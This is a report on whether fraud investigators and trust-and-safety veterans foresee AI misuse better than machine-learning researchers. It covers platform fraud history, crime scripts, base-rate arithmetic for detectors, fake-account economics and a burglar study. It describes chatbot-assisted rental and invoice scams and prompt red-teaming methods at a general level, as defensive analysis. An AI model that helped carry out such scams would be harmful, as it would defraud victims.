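# What Fraud Investigators and Trust-and-Safety Veterans Bring to AI Threat Modeling

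## Trust and safety, fraud investigation and AI threat modeling

AI threat modeling means working out who might use an AI system to cause harm and how they would do it, usually before a company releases the system. Some of the people who do this at AI companies are machine-learning researchers, who build and study the models. Others come from trust and safety, which is internet companies' name for the work of preventing and responding to abuse of an online service, and for the teams that do it. In this report, an abuse specialist is anyone whose expertise comes from handling real abuse, such as a fraud investigator, a trust-and-safety employee, or a crime analyst.

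A company can only test for abuse that somebody there has thought of. Whom it should hire and how early it should involve them therefore depend partly on whether abuse specialists foresee routes to harm that machine-learning researchers miss. No known study has given the same AI system to fraud investigators and machine-learning researchers and compared what they found. The evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from fields unrelated to AI.

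In a hypothetical rental scam, a man copies photographs of an apartment from an old listing and advertises it as his own at a slightly low rent. He asks a chatbot to write the ad, answer the people who respond, and explain politely that he is working abroad, cannot show the place this month and needs a deposit to hold it. The deposits go into the bank account of an acquaintance, who keeps a share and passes on the rest.

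A threat model describes who might cause harm with a system, what they want, what they can do and how they would do it. Here it would describe a person with no technical skill who wants deposits, has several email addresses and someone else's bank account, and needs help with the writing. The misuse pathway is the whole sequence of steps, including copying the photographs and using the acquaintance's account, even though neither step involves the chatbot.

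Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. A red teamer might ask the chatbot for an ad that will cheat people out of their deposits, and record whether it refuses, which it probably would. But the man never asks for that. Each of his messages could have come from an honest landlord, so the company's safeguards (the training, filters, account checks and human review it uses to prevent misuse) have to catch him through other evidence, such as ads for twenty apartments in twenty cities, or linked accounts, which look separate but share a payment card or a device. A rule strict enough to stop him will also produce false positives, in this case real landlords who are abroad.

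A machine-learning researcher who heard this example would see the problem at once. It is unclear who would think of it, or of the many less obvious schemes like it, without being prompted.

*Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, defines abuse as "the technically correct use of the products we build to cause harm". It contrasts this with information security, where an attacker forces a computer system to do something its designers never intended. Tricking a database into giving up private records exploits a security failure, while sending a threat through a messaging service that works perfectly is a trust-and-safety problem. A tester who looks only for malfunctions could miss the threat.

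### Forums, spam and eBay

People moderated online communities before trust and safety became a profession. On the bulletin boards and mailing lists of the pre-commercial internet, researchers and hobbyists settled questions of conduct among themselves and made the first attempts to deal with spam, according to Tech Policy Press' *Learning from the Past to Shape the Future of Digital Trust*. Website owners deleted comments and blocked troublemakers case by case. Almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from the field's professional association, TSPA. What proactive work existed mostly targeted large-scale nuisances, such as people who created accounts in bulk to send spam.

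The name "trust and safety" came into use through commerce. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* (Cryst, Grossman and colleagues) traces a prominent early use to the auction site eBay, which announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" in 1999. At the time, it included customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive.

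eBay relied mostly on its users to police one another. *In Community We Trust* (Boyd, 2002) records that the company's published values began "We believe people are basically good". Buyers and sellers left public feedback after each sale, and a bad record drove away trade. eBay had no systematic way to spot sellers who bid up their own items through accomplices, and depended on users to notice and report them. Meg Whitman, then chief executive, said that 99.97 percent of users had a good trading experience, while 78 percent of the complaints that reached the National Consumers League's Internet Fraud Watch concerned online auctions. Both figures could be right, because even at Whitman's rate, 0.03 percent of the 42.4 million users eBay had registered by 2002 would be more than 12,000 people.

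Boyd worried that newer measures such as insurance and escrow would weaken the community trust on which the site ran, while Calkins (2001), in *My Reputation Always Had More Fun Than Me*, argued that the feedback system had failed to prevent auction fraud effectively. eBay moved toward enforcement, and in 2002 it appointed a former federal prosecutor to head a new "Rules, Trust and Safety" team. Cryst and colleagues note that the team aimed to identify fraud before money passed from buyer to seller. According to a Harvard Law School profile, Rob Chesnut, a former federal prosecutor who became eBay's deputy general counsel, had to handle problems ranging from the sale of lawn darts to investigations that involved state, federal and foreign agencies.

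### PayPal's losses

PayPal, which let people send money by email, launched in October 1999 and had 2.2 million accounts by the middle of 2000. Its founders later told a Stanford audience that they had started out "extremely naive about fraud" (Stanford eCorner, *Coping with Fraud*, 2004). Somebody had warned them that charge-backs would overwhelm the company, but they had never heard the term. A charge-back is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it, and PayPal stood to bear the loss. After six months without any, the founders concluded that people were fundamentally good. Then the charge-backs began to arrive. They lag behind the fraud because cardholders need time to receive a statement, find a charge they do not recognize and complain.

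Someone who knew the card business had foreseen the route to harm that the people building the product missed. This is a small piece of evidence for the value of experience, though the stories successful people tell about their early mistakes are often unreliable. At least one number in this story looks wrong. The founders remembered losing about $12 million a month to fraud in June 2000, but PayPal's *Form 10-K* (2002), an annual report to US securities regulators, gives a provision for transaction losses of $11.0 million for all of 2000, including $2.6 million for April through June. The remembered figure is closer to PayPal's losses from all causes, which averaged about $16 million a month that quarter.

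PayPal's transaction losses rose from 1.04 percent of payment volume in the second quarter of 2000 to 1.21 percent in the third, then fell to 0.61 percent in the fourth. PayPal attributed the decline to its new risk controls and software, and to a drop in the share of payment volume funded by credit cards, from 81 percent in the spring to 57 percent by the end of the year. Some of the improvement therefore came from having fewer card payments to reverse.

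The founders described a race in which PayPal developed new ways to stop theft while "Russian mobsters", whom they called the primary culprits, developed new ways to steal. They said competitors who could not keep up went under. A 2001 conviction supports part of this account. A jury found Vasiliy Gorshkov, a 26-year-old from Chelyabinsk, guilty on 20 counts of conspiracy, computer crime and fraud against PayPal, two banks and an internet provider, according to *Russian Computer Hacker Convicted by Jury*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington. The office also said that FBI agents who copied data from computers in Russia found large databases of stolen card details. The conviction establishes that Russian criminals were among PayPal's attackers, but not that they were behind most of the fraud.

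PayPal responded with both software and staff. A system called IGOR monitored relationships between accounts and transactions to limit losses once stolen money was inside. A second system, ILYA, screened money on its way in and out. By June 2001 the company also had a 75-person Fraud and Investigations team, according to its letter to Congress in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *On-Line Fraud and Crime* (2001). It was also helping the FBI with a nationwide sweep in which prosecutors charged about 90 people. PayPal later told investors that its staff's "experience and cumulative knowledge" of fraudsters was an advantage in its own right, alongside the software. Companies do make such claims to investors, but PayPal had by then spent money to gain that knowledge.

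The contest with fraudsters also continued after the point where the founders' story ends. PayPal's provision for losses rose from about 0.33 percent of payment volume in the spring of 2001 to 0.42 percent in the last three months of the year, although the founders recalled a fraud rate that kept falling.

PayPal's anti-fraud measures also hurt honest customers. Salon (2001) reported that small traders who had helped make PayPal popular were trying to organize class-action lawsuits over the measures. PayPal's representatives admitted mistakes but held that the attacks by Russian, Nigerian and Indonesian gangs justified aggressive tactics.

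PayPal's history complicates its use as an argument for hiring investigators. By the founders' account, the company more or less became a research operation for beating fraud, and much of what worked was software that engineers wrote. These technologists became abuse specialists on the job, after the losses had started.

### Social media and a professional association

The first trust-and-safety teams dealt with fraud, scams, phishing and spam, according to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*. The work shifted as social media services such as Myspace, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter published enormous amounts of material from their users, and the companies built teams to write and enforce rules about it. They later added specialists in particular kinds of abuse, staff for more languages, and automated detection. TSPA reports that companies set up many teams partly to comply with statutes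 such as the US copyright act of 1998, which helps explain why some of those teams still sit close to the legal department.

Facebook's leaders shared the optimism of eBay's and PayPal's early days. Alex Stamos, who was the company's chief security officer until he left for Stanford, recalls that they liked to imagine the good their products would do and spent little time on harmful uses. Stamos and colleagues think most platforms that let people communicate start from the assumption that people are good and will use the product as its designers intended. They also complain that new companies keep running into problems that others first dealt with decades ago.

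AI researchers could not simply have read up on what trust-and-safety teams had learned, partly because companies kept their internal rules and enforcement methods secret. According to *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, by Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, companies did not want abusers to learn their methods, feared for their staff's safety, worried about users' privacy, and were unsure how much coordination between companies the law allowed. Practitioners passed on what they knew through mentoring and over coffee, which made it hard to plan ahead.

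The trust and safety field began to open up in 2018, when staff from several companies spoke publicly about their work at a content moderation conference at Santa Clara University. The law professor Eric Goldman had been looking into whether the field's workers needed their own organization, and he recounts in *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* that he and Clara Tsao started preliminary work on one in January 2019. The Trust & Safety Professional Association launched in June 2020 with support from Facebook, Google, Airbnb, Twitter, Pinterest and others. In their announcement, *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety*, Cai, Macgillivray and colleagues (2020) observed that content policy and moderation get most of the public attention, but that the field also includes people who handle financial risk and fraud, people who answer police requests,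 and engineers who automate enforcement. Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) say in *Priorities and exclusions within Trust and Safety industry standards* that researchers still know little about how far the new professional standards have changed moderation itself.

### Different jobs, different knowledge

"Trust and safety experience" can mean several things, and a company that wants help with a threat model should ask which.

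Content policy staff write the rules, so they learn where a line is hard to draw and which harmless uses a ban would also block. Moderators apply those rules to large numbers of posts and accounts, so they know what common abuse currently looks like, though they tend to see it one item at a time. Fraud investigators start from a loss or a suspicious account and follow identities and payments to learn how a scheme makes money and how its operator hides. Threat intelligence analysts study particular groups over months or years and learn how they organize their work and what they do after a company bans them. Many people have done more than one of these jobs.

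Stamos and colleagues show how the jobs fit together in an invented case. A social media company decides to add short videos. Before launch, a policy manager and several people from operations brainstorm about the risks. They foresee that traffickers might use videos to advertise the sexual exploitation of children, because traffickers have already used the company's messaging service that way. After launch, a manager checking moderators' decisions notices about a dozen seemingly unrelated accounts whose videos share the same phrases and similar locations. The videos break no rule, and the manager lacks the data to connect the accounts. An investigator who used to be an FBI analyst traces them all to one phone. Private messages confirm the crime, and a former prosecutor on the staff takes the case to the authorities.

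The case is fictional, so it is evidence only of how experienced practitioners think the work should go. In their account, the planners foresee the crime from experience with an older product, but they miss the form it takes. Moderators and investigators have to work that out.

OpenAI divides the work along similar lines. Staff on its account integrity team check whether customers are who they claim to be. OpenAI's *Fraud & Risk Analyst*, a job description, details the team's work on shell companies, impersonation, sanctions, and abuse of paid access. A separate team investigates misuse of the products so that colleagues can write policies and build safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator*. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes a threat intelligence team within the security department that looks for adversaries who try to break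 into the company's systems as well as those who misuse its models.

### The move to AI companies

Dave Willner's career spans most of this history. He joined Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. He became one of its original moderators, wrote the company's first systematic content policies and built the team that maintained them. He left in 2013 and worked at Airbnb from 2015 to 2021, where he built the community policy team. Then he went to OpenAI, first as a consultant and later as its first Head of Trust and Safety, according to *Dave Willner*, a biography from the Institute for Security and Technology. His background is in rules and moderation, and someone who had spent those years tracing stolen cards would have brought different knowledge to the same job.

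By 2026 AI companies were advertising for much narrower experience. Anthropic's *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams* (2026), an April job advertisement, offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year for a trust-and-safety professional with a focused background in fraud, scams or financial crime. Anthropic wanted someone who could recognize schemes such as romance scams and advance-fee fraud and explain how they appear on AI platforms. The duties included developing "detailed threat models" for fraud and turning them into policy that the company could enforce. The new hire would also help decide how many false positives to accept in exchange for catching more abuse, the same trade-off over which PayPal's customers had wanted to sue.

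OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* (2026), a job advertisement from March, is for a post dealing with violence and terrorism. OpenAI looked for at least 12 years' experience tracking dangerous people or doing casework with them, and listed law enforcement, crisis response, psychology and licensed social work among the suitable backgrounds. The company has since used the title for a quite different post, *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*, which concerns how models themselves behave in real-world conditions.

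These advertisements are good evidence that AI companies value abuse specialists and, in Anthropic's case, that the job includes threat modeling. We cannot learn from them whom the companies hired, or whether those people thought of anything their colleagues had missed.

Machine-learning researchers usually come from a different background than their colleagues in fraud investigation. They typically study computer science, mathematics or statistics, and learn to frame a question that an experiment can settle, train a model, and test it on examples held back from training. Much safety work needs those skills. A researcher is likely to know far better than a fraud investigator why a model that refuses a request will grant the same request in different words, or how to search through thousands of wordings automatically. Some researchers specialize in attacks on models and think about adversaries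 all day. But their training seldom includes casework, such as reading a victim's complaint, tracing the payment, closing the account, and seeing the same scammer return a week later with a new phone number.

Stamos describes that gap from the technical side. He studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, where security was not yet a core subject, and he expected to work on conventional security as a security chief. Most of the harm he met at Yahoo and Facebook had "no interesting technical component". He has since built a Stanford course on such harm, so he has a stake in the view that engineers need one. By his count, hundreds of its alumni have gone to work in technology companies, civil society and government, and dozens of other universities have offered similar courses, so younger engineers may have been taught more about abuse than he was.

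Many people already have both backgrounds. Badiei and colleagues list lawyers, engineers, social workers, former police and customer-service staff among trust-and-safety professionals. OpenAI requires its violence investigator to know Python and have at least two years' experience helping to automate the work. Anthropic has sought software engineers with a computer science degree or comparable experience who had preferably worked on spam, fraud or abuse. In another posting, it sought machine-learning infrastructure engineers, ideally with experience in areas such as fraud detection or content moderation. Anyone comparing investigators with machine-learning researchers would have to decide which group to put these people in.

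## How abuse specialists analyze a system, and why that might help

Abuse specialists tend to start with an offender and work toward the product, whereas people who test AI models usually start with the model and look for ways to make it misbehave. The theoretical case for bringing abuse specialists into threat modeling rests on this starting point and on the claim that casework has taught them what offenders do before and after using the product. Only experiments can settle whether that claim is true.

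A hypothetical invoice fraud illustrates the method. A joinery firm buys timber from a regular supplier and pays by bank transfer. An offender gets into the supplier's email, finds a large unpaid invoice to the firm, changes the account number on it, and sends it to the firm with a friendly note, written by a chatbot, about the supplier's new bank.

### The offender's income

For *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed practitioners who had fought advertising fraud at online platforms. Several of the questions they recommended were about money: where it comes from, why this person is paying to advertise, and what happens to a customer between clicking the ad and buying something. An investigator has to leave the platform to answer the last question, but the interviewees said companies often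 stop at the page the ad links to.

The invoice fraud succeeds only if the joiner pays before the supplier calls about the bill. The offender therefore needs a real unpaid invoice, a bank account that does not lead back to them, and a few days before anyone notices, but not thousands of messages. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees made a similar point about illegal sellers, who would rather get a thousand well-targeted views in ten minutes and then disappear than get ten million views. A company that looked only for unusually heavy use would miss both.

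The goal also determines which crime the analyst is looking at. Someone who asks a chatbot for fifty notes about changed bank details might be planning fifty frauds or selling templates to other fraudsters. The seller never contacts victims or needs a bank account for stolen payments, so safeguards aimed at those steps would not affect the seller directly.

### The crime script

The standard tool for the next step is the crime script, which comes from criminology. It is a step-by-step description of how offenders carry out a type of crime, from preparation to collecting the proceeds. Derek Cornish proposed it in 1994 in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He adapted a theory from cognitive science that people store routine events as scripts. The script for a restaurant meal, for example, is to enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat,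 get the check, pay, and leave.

Cornish recommended starting with a general list of stages (preparation, entering the setting, creating the right conditions, the act, the aftermath, the exit) and fitting the facts of a particular crime into it. An analyst who builds the sequence only from what offenders happen to mention will not notice what they left out. With the list, a blank stage is hard to overlook. A tester who had stopped at an AI chatbot's answer would see the blank beside "aftermath" and have to ask how the offender gets paid.

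Anyone, including a machine-learning researcher, can use a blank form, but experience matters when filling it in. Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023), in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, reviewed 19 studies of phishing, romance scams, ransomware and other online crimes, and found three recurring elements. Offenders communicate with the victim, recruit helpers from outside their own circle, and use money mules, who take in stolen money and pass it on, as the acquaintance did in the rental scam.

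Some of the helpers are surprising, such as the postal workers in one scheme in the review who intercepted letters containing new logins for online bank accounts. It is hard to see how studying a language model would lead anyone to consider corrupt postal workers, but someone who had worked on such a case would know to ask whether mail could be intercepted.

The scripts also have weaknesses. Leclerc and Morgenthaler complain that many of the studies described only a few stages, so nobody could reconstruct the whole crime. In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) seek to repair the approach, arguing that the psychological idea Cornish borrowed was unclear and too narrow for how criminologists now use it.

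Cornish also noted that professionals know some stages better than others because of what their jobs reward. Police concentrate on detection, so they may pay more attention to how thieves disguise a stolen car than to facts that would help prevent the theft. Similarly, a payments investigator might describe in detail how the offender moves the joiner's money but say little about how the offender found the joiner. If a company hired only payments investigators, all of its threat models would have the same imbalance.

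### Where the chatbot comes in

With the script written, the analyst marks the steps that involve the AI system and asks who could interrupt each one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing sets out Cornish's script for car theft in this way, with a preventive measure beside each step, such as an immobilizer where the thief starts the car and a barrier at the exit from the parking lot. The invoice fraud would look something like this:

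| Step | The chatbot's part | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the supplier's mailbox | None | Supplier, email provider |
| Find a large unpaid invoice | Perhaps summarizing or translating messages | Email provider, AI company |
| Recruit a money mule | Perhaps writing a job ad | Job site, bank |
| Change the account number on the invoice | None | Hardly anyone |
| Write the note about the new bank | Writes it | AI company |
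| Send the note and answer questions | Writes the answers | Email provider, or the joiner by phoning the supplier |
| Receive the payment and move it on | None | Banks |
| Open new accounts and start again | None, but the AI company sees the new sign-up | AI company, phone and card companies |

*Describing attacks with crime script analysis*, by security researchers at the networking company Cisco's Talos group, does this for a closely related crime, in which the offender poses as a boss and emails an employee to demand an urgent payment. Talos notes that AI can automate the early research steps and the writing of a convincing message. An AI company might notice one customer repeatedly researching targets or generating many such messages. But Talos considers delivery the most effective stage for intervention, when an email provider can block a sender who behaves oddly. An AI company that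 did this exercise might find that another company has the best safeguard, and that it could help most by sharing what it knows.

Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) apply the same reasoning to a longer model in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, which draws on the work of Meta's threat intelligence teams. They divide online operations into ten links and argue that breaking any one of them can disrupt at least part of an operation. Most such models begin when the attacker researches a target, but theirs begins earlier because an operation usually needs email addresses, phone numbers and accounts before it can do research on social media. The early start is useful to an AI company because the company can observe sign-up, which comes before the first prompt.

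### One prompt or the whole account

Prompt testing works differently. In a guide published by Indicator, the founder of Google's Content Adversarial Red Team advises testers to define the harms they care about, invent personas, build a library of prompts, explore, sort the successes into types of failure, and then run an optimized attack. A tester might play a clerk at the timber supplier and ask for the note in thirty ways. The result would be an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing a harmful output.

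That number would mean very little here. Companies do change banks and write to tell their customers, so a model that produced the note all thirty times would be behaving correctly. If the AI company responded to the test by making the model refuse, it would annoy honest suppliers and delay the offender by perhaps ten minutes, since old notes of this kind are easy to copy.

As in the rental scam, the evidence is in the account's history. A supplier might change banks once in ten years, so an account that has written bank-change notes for nineteen unrelated businesses this month needs some explanation. If the offender spreads the work over nineteen accounts, the analyst has to find what connects them. Gurley and Allen's interviewees were most confident when a new account shared a device, internet address or payment information with one they had already removed.

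Prompt testing answers some questions better than an account's history does. *Red-teaming: Why it's both imperfect & essential*, a practitioner's essay, separates two things a tester can learn: whether the safeguards respond, and what the model can do once somebody gets past them. An account's history is a poor guide to the second. It also helps little when a single answer would be dangerous, as with the essay's example of instructions for making sarin, because by the time a pattern appears, the user has what they came for. The essay also describes a choice testers constantly face between exploring one scenario deeply and covering many lightly. A crime script could help with that choice by showing which scenarios depend on the model at all.

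### Why one signal is not enough

Fraud detection is harder because most users are honest. Suppose an AI company has 10 million accounts, and fraudsters run 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000. The company builds a detector that looks for accounts sharing a device with other accounts. It catches 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts, or 9,000, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones, or 99,900. About 92 percent of the flagged accounts are therefore honest.

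The detector flags 9,000 fraudulent accounts and 1 percent of the 9,990,000 honest ones, or 99,900. Only about 8 percent of the 108,900 flagged accounts are fraudulent, so a company that banned every flagged account would ban eleven honest customers for every fraudster. If a reviewer instead spent five minutes on each flagged account, the reviews would take about 9,000 hours.

People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy. They judge an alarm by how good the detector is and forget how rare its target is. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives a milder example. If 1 percent of network traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90 percent of the time, about 92 percent of alarms are still false.

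A higher catch rate would hardly help. If the device detector caught every one of the 10,000 fraudulent accounts, the share of flagged accounts that were fraudulent would rise only from 8 to 9 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, with the catch rate still at 90 percent, would raise it to 47 percent. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits the performance of systems that detect computer break-ins.

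Suppose the company adds a second signal, whether an account has written bank-change notes for several unrelated businesses, and finds it in 80 percent of fraudulent accounts and 0.5 percent of honest ones. If the two signals are independent, 7,200 of the 9,000 flagged fraudsters also have the second signal, as do about 500 of the 99,900 flagged honest customers. About 94 percent of the accounts with both signals are fraudulent.

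Working in odds gives the same result. Before any signal, the odds that an account is fraudulent are 1 to 999. Sharing a device is 90 times as common among fraudsters as among honest users (90 percent against 1 percent), and the invoice pattern is 160 times as common (80 percent against 0.5 percent). Multiplying 1/999 by 90 and then by 160 gives odds of about 14.4 to 1, or 94 percent. Requiring both signals makes the company's flags more accurate but misses more fraud, since it catches 72 percent of fraudulent accounts instead of 90 percent.

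The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. Among honest users, accounts that share a device must be no more or less likely than others to show the invoice pattern. Bookkeepers break this assumption because one bookkeeper may run accounts for a dozen clients from the same laptop and write to customers on behalf of all of them, which sets off both signals for the same innocent reason. In the worst case, every honest account with the invoice pattern also shares a device. Both signals would then appear on 49,950 honest accounts and 7,200 fraudulent ones, so the share of fraud would be about 13 percent, not the 94 percent an analyst would get by multiplying the rates.

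An abuse specialist could contribute knowledge of the honest people who look like criminals. Gurley and Allen's interviewees insisted that "one signal is never enough" and gave ordinary reasons, such as customers who move house and families who share a business account. They also described small advertisers who came under suspicion because a consultant with access to their account had been involved in fraud elsewhere. Once a product has been running for a while, a data scientist can measure how often honest users show the same signals as fraudsters, and may not need anybody's experience. Before launch there is no data to measure, so somebody has to think of these honest users in advance.

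A company can also wait for more evidence before it acts, but the offender continues in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes the decision to wait in computer networks, where responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

### What an account costs the offender

How much that delay matters depends on the offender's finances. An account is worth opening if:

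**daily income × days before a ban > cost of the account**

Getting a fake account through text-message verification, which many sites use to tie each account to a real phone, can be very cheap. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track what sellers charge for this. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) gives a typical price of less than 30 US cents, and Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reports prices as low as 8 cents. Prices are higher in Japan and Australia, which the researchers attribute to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. These figures cover only the phone check. A paid chatbot account also needs a payment card, and perhaps a device the company has not seen before.

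Suppose an account costs 30 cents and brings in $2 a day. The offender breaks even after about three and a half hours, and few companies could reliably find and ban the account that fast. If the AI company demands better proof of identity, and this raises the cost of a usable fake account to $20, the offender needs ten days to break even. If the company's checks have a 20 percent chance of catching the account on any given day, the average account lasts five days and earns $10, half of what it cost.

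On each of those days, the checks miss 80 percent of the fraudulent accounts still running, but the offender still loses money. A safeguard can therefore work without stopping every attempt. Gurley and Allen report that practitioners likewise judge fraud prevention by whether it makes the crime "not worth the effort". A red team testing the same checks might record an 80 percent attack success rate and conclude that the checks failed.

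For the AI company, the relevant income is the extra money that the chatbot makes possible. A successful invoice fraud might bring in $8,000, far more than the $20 price of an account, but an offender who writes well might earn almost as much without the chatbot. A modest cost is then enough to drive them away, though they may go to another company's chatbot. The practitioners described fraudsters as constantly testing platforms to find the easiest one, so a company can succeed by this measure while the joiner loses just as much.

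Break-even reasoning also assumes that the offender wants an income. Someone who needs a single dangerous answer, and would gladly pay $20 for it, hardly cares how many days pass before a ban. Against that person, a safeguard that fails 80 percent of the time is a bad one.

### After the ban

A tester who reports a problem can check the repair by running the same prompts again, but an offender who is blocked may try something else. Cornish observed that criminals, unlike restaurant customers, carry out their scripts in a hostile environment, and that experienced ones keep alternatives ready for the obstacles they can foresee. The last task in the analysis is to predict which alternative the offender will choose.

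After a ban, the invoice fraudster will probably replace whatever is cheapest. That is the phone number and email address, because a new card costs more and a new device more still. Banning phone numbers will therefore mostly lead fraudsters to buy new ones. Gurley and Allen's interviewees recognize returning offenders largely by what has stayed the same. The device, the payment details or the text of the ads on the new account match an account they removed, and sometimes the new email address is a slight variation on the old one.

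Other moves are harder to counter, and a threat model that ends with "ban the account" leaves them out. The offender could write two notes from each account instead of nineteen from one, or take over an honest customer's account. The practitioners said that advertising fraudsters like old accounts in good standing, and gave the example of an account that a local politician had stopped using after a campaign. Nimmo and Hutchins treat such behavior as a separate link, "enabling longevity", and mention operations that hand control of their pages to people who don't know what they are part of.

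### The case for reusing old lessons

In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) argues more broadly that AI safety should build on what trust and safety has already learned. She has worked on safety at TikTok and Rockstar Games, and she sees AI companies repeating the mistakes that led to the "techlash", the public anger at technology companies in the late 2010s. She thinks many problems in AI safety closely parallel ones her profession spent two decades learning to handle, and that AI is spreading too fast for companies to learn it all again. She points out that Islamic State material had circulated for years before social media companies set up a formal body for sharing information about terrorist content.

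Vykhrest concludes that companies should bring social and subject expertise into their safety teams, consider safety from the first design, publish what they find (including failures), prepare for harms that nobody foresaw, and work with the communities most likely to be harmed. Several of these lessons apply directly to threat modeling. She wants companies to assess risks while a product is still an idea, and to involve child-development or mental-health specialists throughout rather than only when red teaming starts. She also thinks that red teaming by technical experts misses kinds of risk that are obvious to people who have lived with the relevant vulnerabilities.

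Carozza and Nossel (2025) make a similar argument in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions. They noted in December 2025 that Meta's published use policy for its AI ran to just over three pages, while the rules for its social networks ran to roughly 80. They predicted that the AI policy would run into the same difficulties of interpretation that had made the social network rules so long. They also note that the comparison is limited because disputes about social media mostly concern what users post, while disputes about chatbots concern what the company's own product tells the user.

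These arguments rest on analogy, and the people making them have some career interest in the conclusion. Vykhrest's best example is Meta's leaked policy allowing chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, but almost anyone could probably have foreseen that danger, which makes it weak evidence for specialists in particular. People at Meta may have seen the danger but had no power to stop it, and hiring more people who could see it would not fix that.

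### The objection from novelty

Vykhrest concedes that frontier AI raises new problems, including systems that act on their own. A critic could go further and argue that expertise in crime scripts is expertise in the past, because the scripts come from crimes that have already happened. Leclerc and Morgenthaler say that researchers should update scripts regularly, and they knew of no script study of money laundering through gift cards or cryptocurrency, though both were commonplace by 2023. Nimmo and Hutchins restrict their model to behavior that investigators can observe or establish with high confidence, and they designed it mainly for operations in which people target people. An investigator who relied on crime scripts or this model might be slow to imagine a crime carried out mostly by software agents, or one that no human could have committed before.

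But new technology often changes one step of an old crime and leaves the rest unchanged. The invoice fraud, for example, would still need an unpaid bill and a money mule even if the chatbot were ten times as capable. Stamos and colleagues say that almost every harm in their textbook is older than the internet and that knowing a harm's history helps predict what comes next, although they acknowledge that their draft does not yet fully cover AI.

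Even so, a change to one step can mislead an expert who knows the whole script. Talos describes an attempt to trick the treasurer of a small community sports club into making a payment. Such frauds used to take so much research that offenders mostly pursued larger businesses, and a fraud investigator might well have said, from experience, that nobody would bother with a sports club. Once AI does the research, small victims become profitable, even though the steps of the fraud are the same.

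The two views lead to different predictions. If Vykhrest is right, most misuse found after an AI system's release should follow familiar scripts, with the AI taking over a few steps. If abuse specialists and machine-learning researchers are shown the same system before release, the specialists should describe more of the steps that happen outside it, and more of the routes they describe should later turn out to be real. Their advantage should be largest for fraud, harassment and other crimes with a long history.

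If the critic is right, a substantial share of serious harm should come by routes with no close precedent. On those routes, specialists should do no better than researchers, and perhaps worse, because they would keep relying on cases they remember. Researchers should do best where the harm depends on what the model can do, and any advantage specialists have should shrink as models improve.

Both could be right about different crimes, so a fair test would have to score familiar and unfamiliar harms separately. Counting the misuse that companies discover would not be enough, because investigators look for patterns they know and so find old schemes more easily than new ones. A scheme that everyone would have predicted also gives a company no reason to prefer one kind of expert over another.

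## Studies of criminals, detectives and novices

Researchers can more easily use houses than chatbots to test whether casework changes what people notice. Psychologists have recorded how burglars and other people behave on the same virtual street, and researchers have run similar comparisons with lies and software. Experience helped in some of these tasks and made no measurable difference in others.

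### Burglars on a virtual street

Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019), in *Learning on the job*, asked 56 experienced burglars in British prisons to burgle a virtual house on a laptop. They gave the same task to 50 prisoners with no experience of burglary and 55 people outside prison. They recruited the last group through places such as job centers so that the groups would be similar in age, income and occupation. Including the other prisoners makes it possible to separate burglary skill from traits that prisoners share. *Personality and burglary* compared 181 imprisoned burglars with 172 university students, but had no comparison group of other prisoners.

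Participants walked around a row of five houses, chose one, got in through a door or an upstairs window, and took what they wanted from as many as 159 items. They slowed down as they picked things up, and had to drop the goods in the hallway to recover their speed. The software recorded their routes, times and everything they stole.

| Average or share | Burglars | Other prisoners | Nonoffenders |
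|---|---|---|---|
| Distance walked before going in | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose a house at the end of the row | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Went in at the rear | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Items stolen | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value of the haul | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |

The burglars covered the extra ground outside in about the same time as everyone else. Once inside, they spent 45 percent of their time on the floor with the main bedroom and the study, and 39 percent on the floor below, while the other groups showed no clear preference between the two. The researchers had hidden the most valuable small items (a ring, a necklace and a passport) in a jewelry box inside a filing cabinet. Fourteen or fifteen burglars found each item, compared with six to eight of the other prisoners and six nonoffenders, but about three quarters of the burglars missed each one.

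The burglars' haul was worth the least, although the differences in value could easily be due to chance. Nee and colleagues explain that the nonoffenders rushed from room to room grabbing televisions and computers, which gave them a better but unrealistic result. That is plausible, since participants didn't have to carry the goods away. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how burglars work than of how much they gain. In an earlier trial with six former burglars and six students, the former burglars took the more valuable haul.

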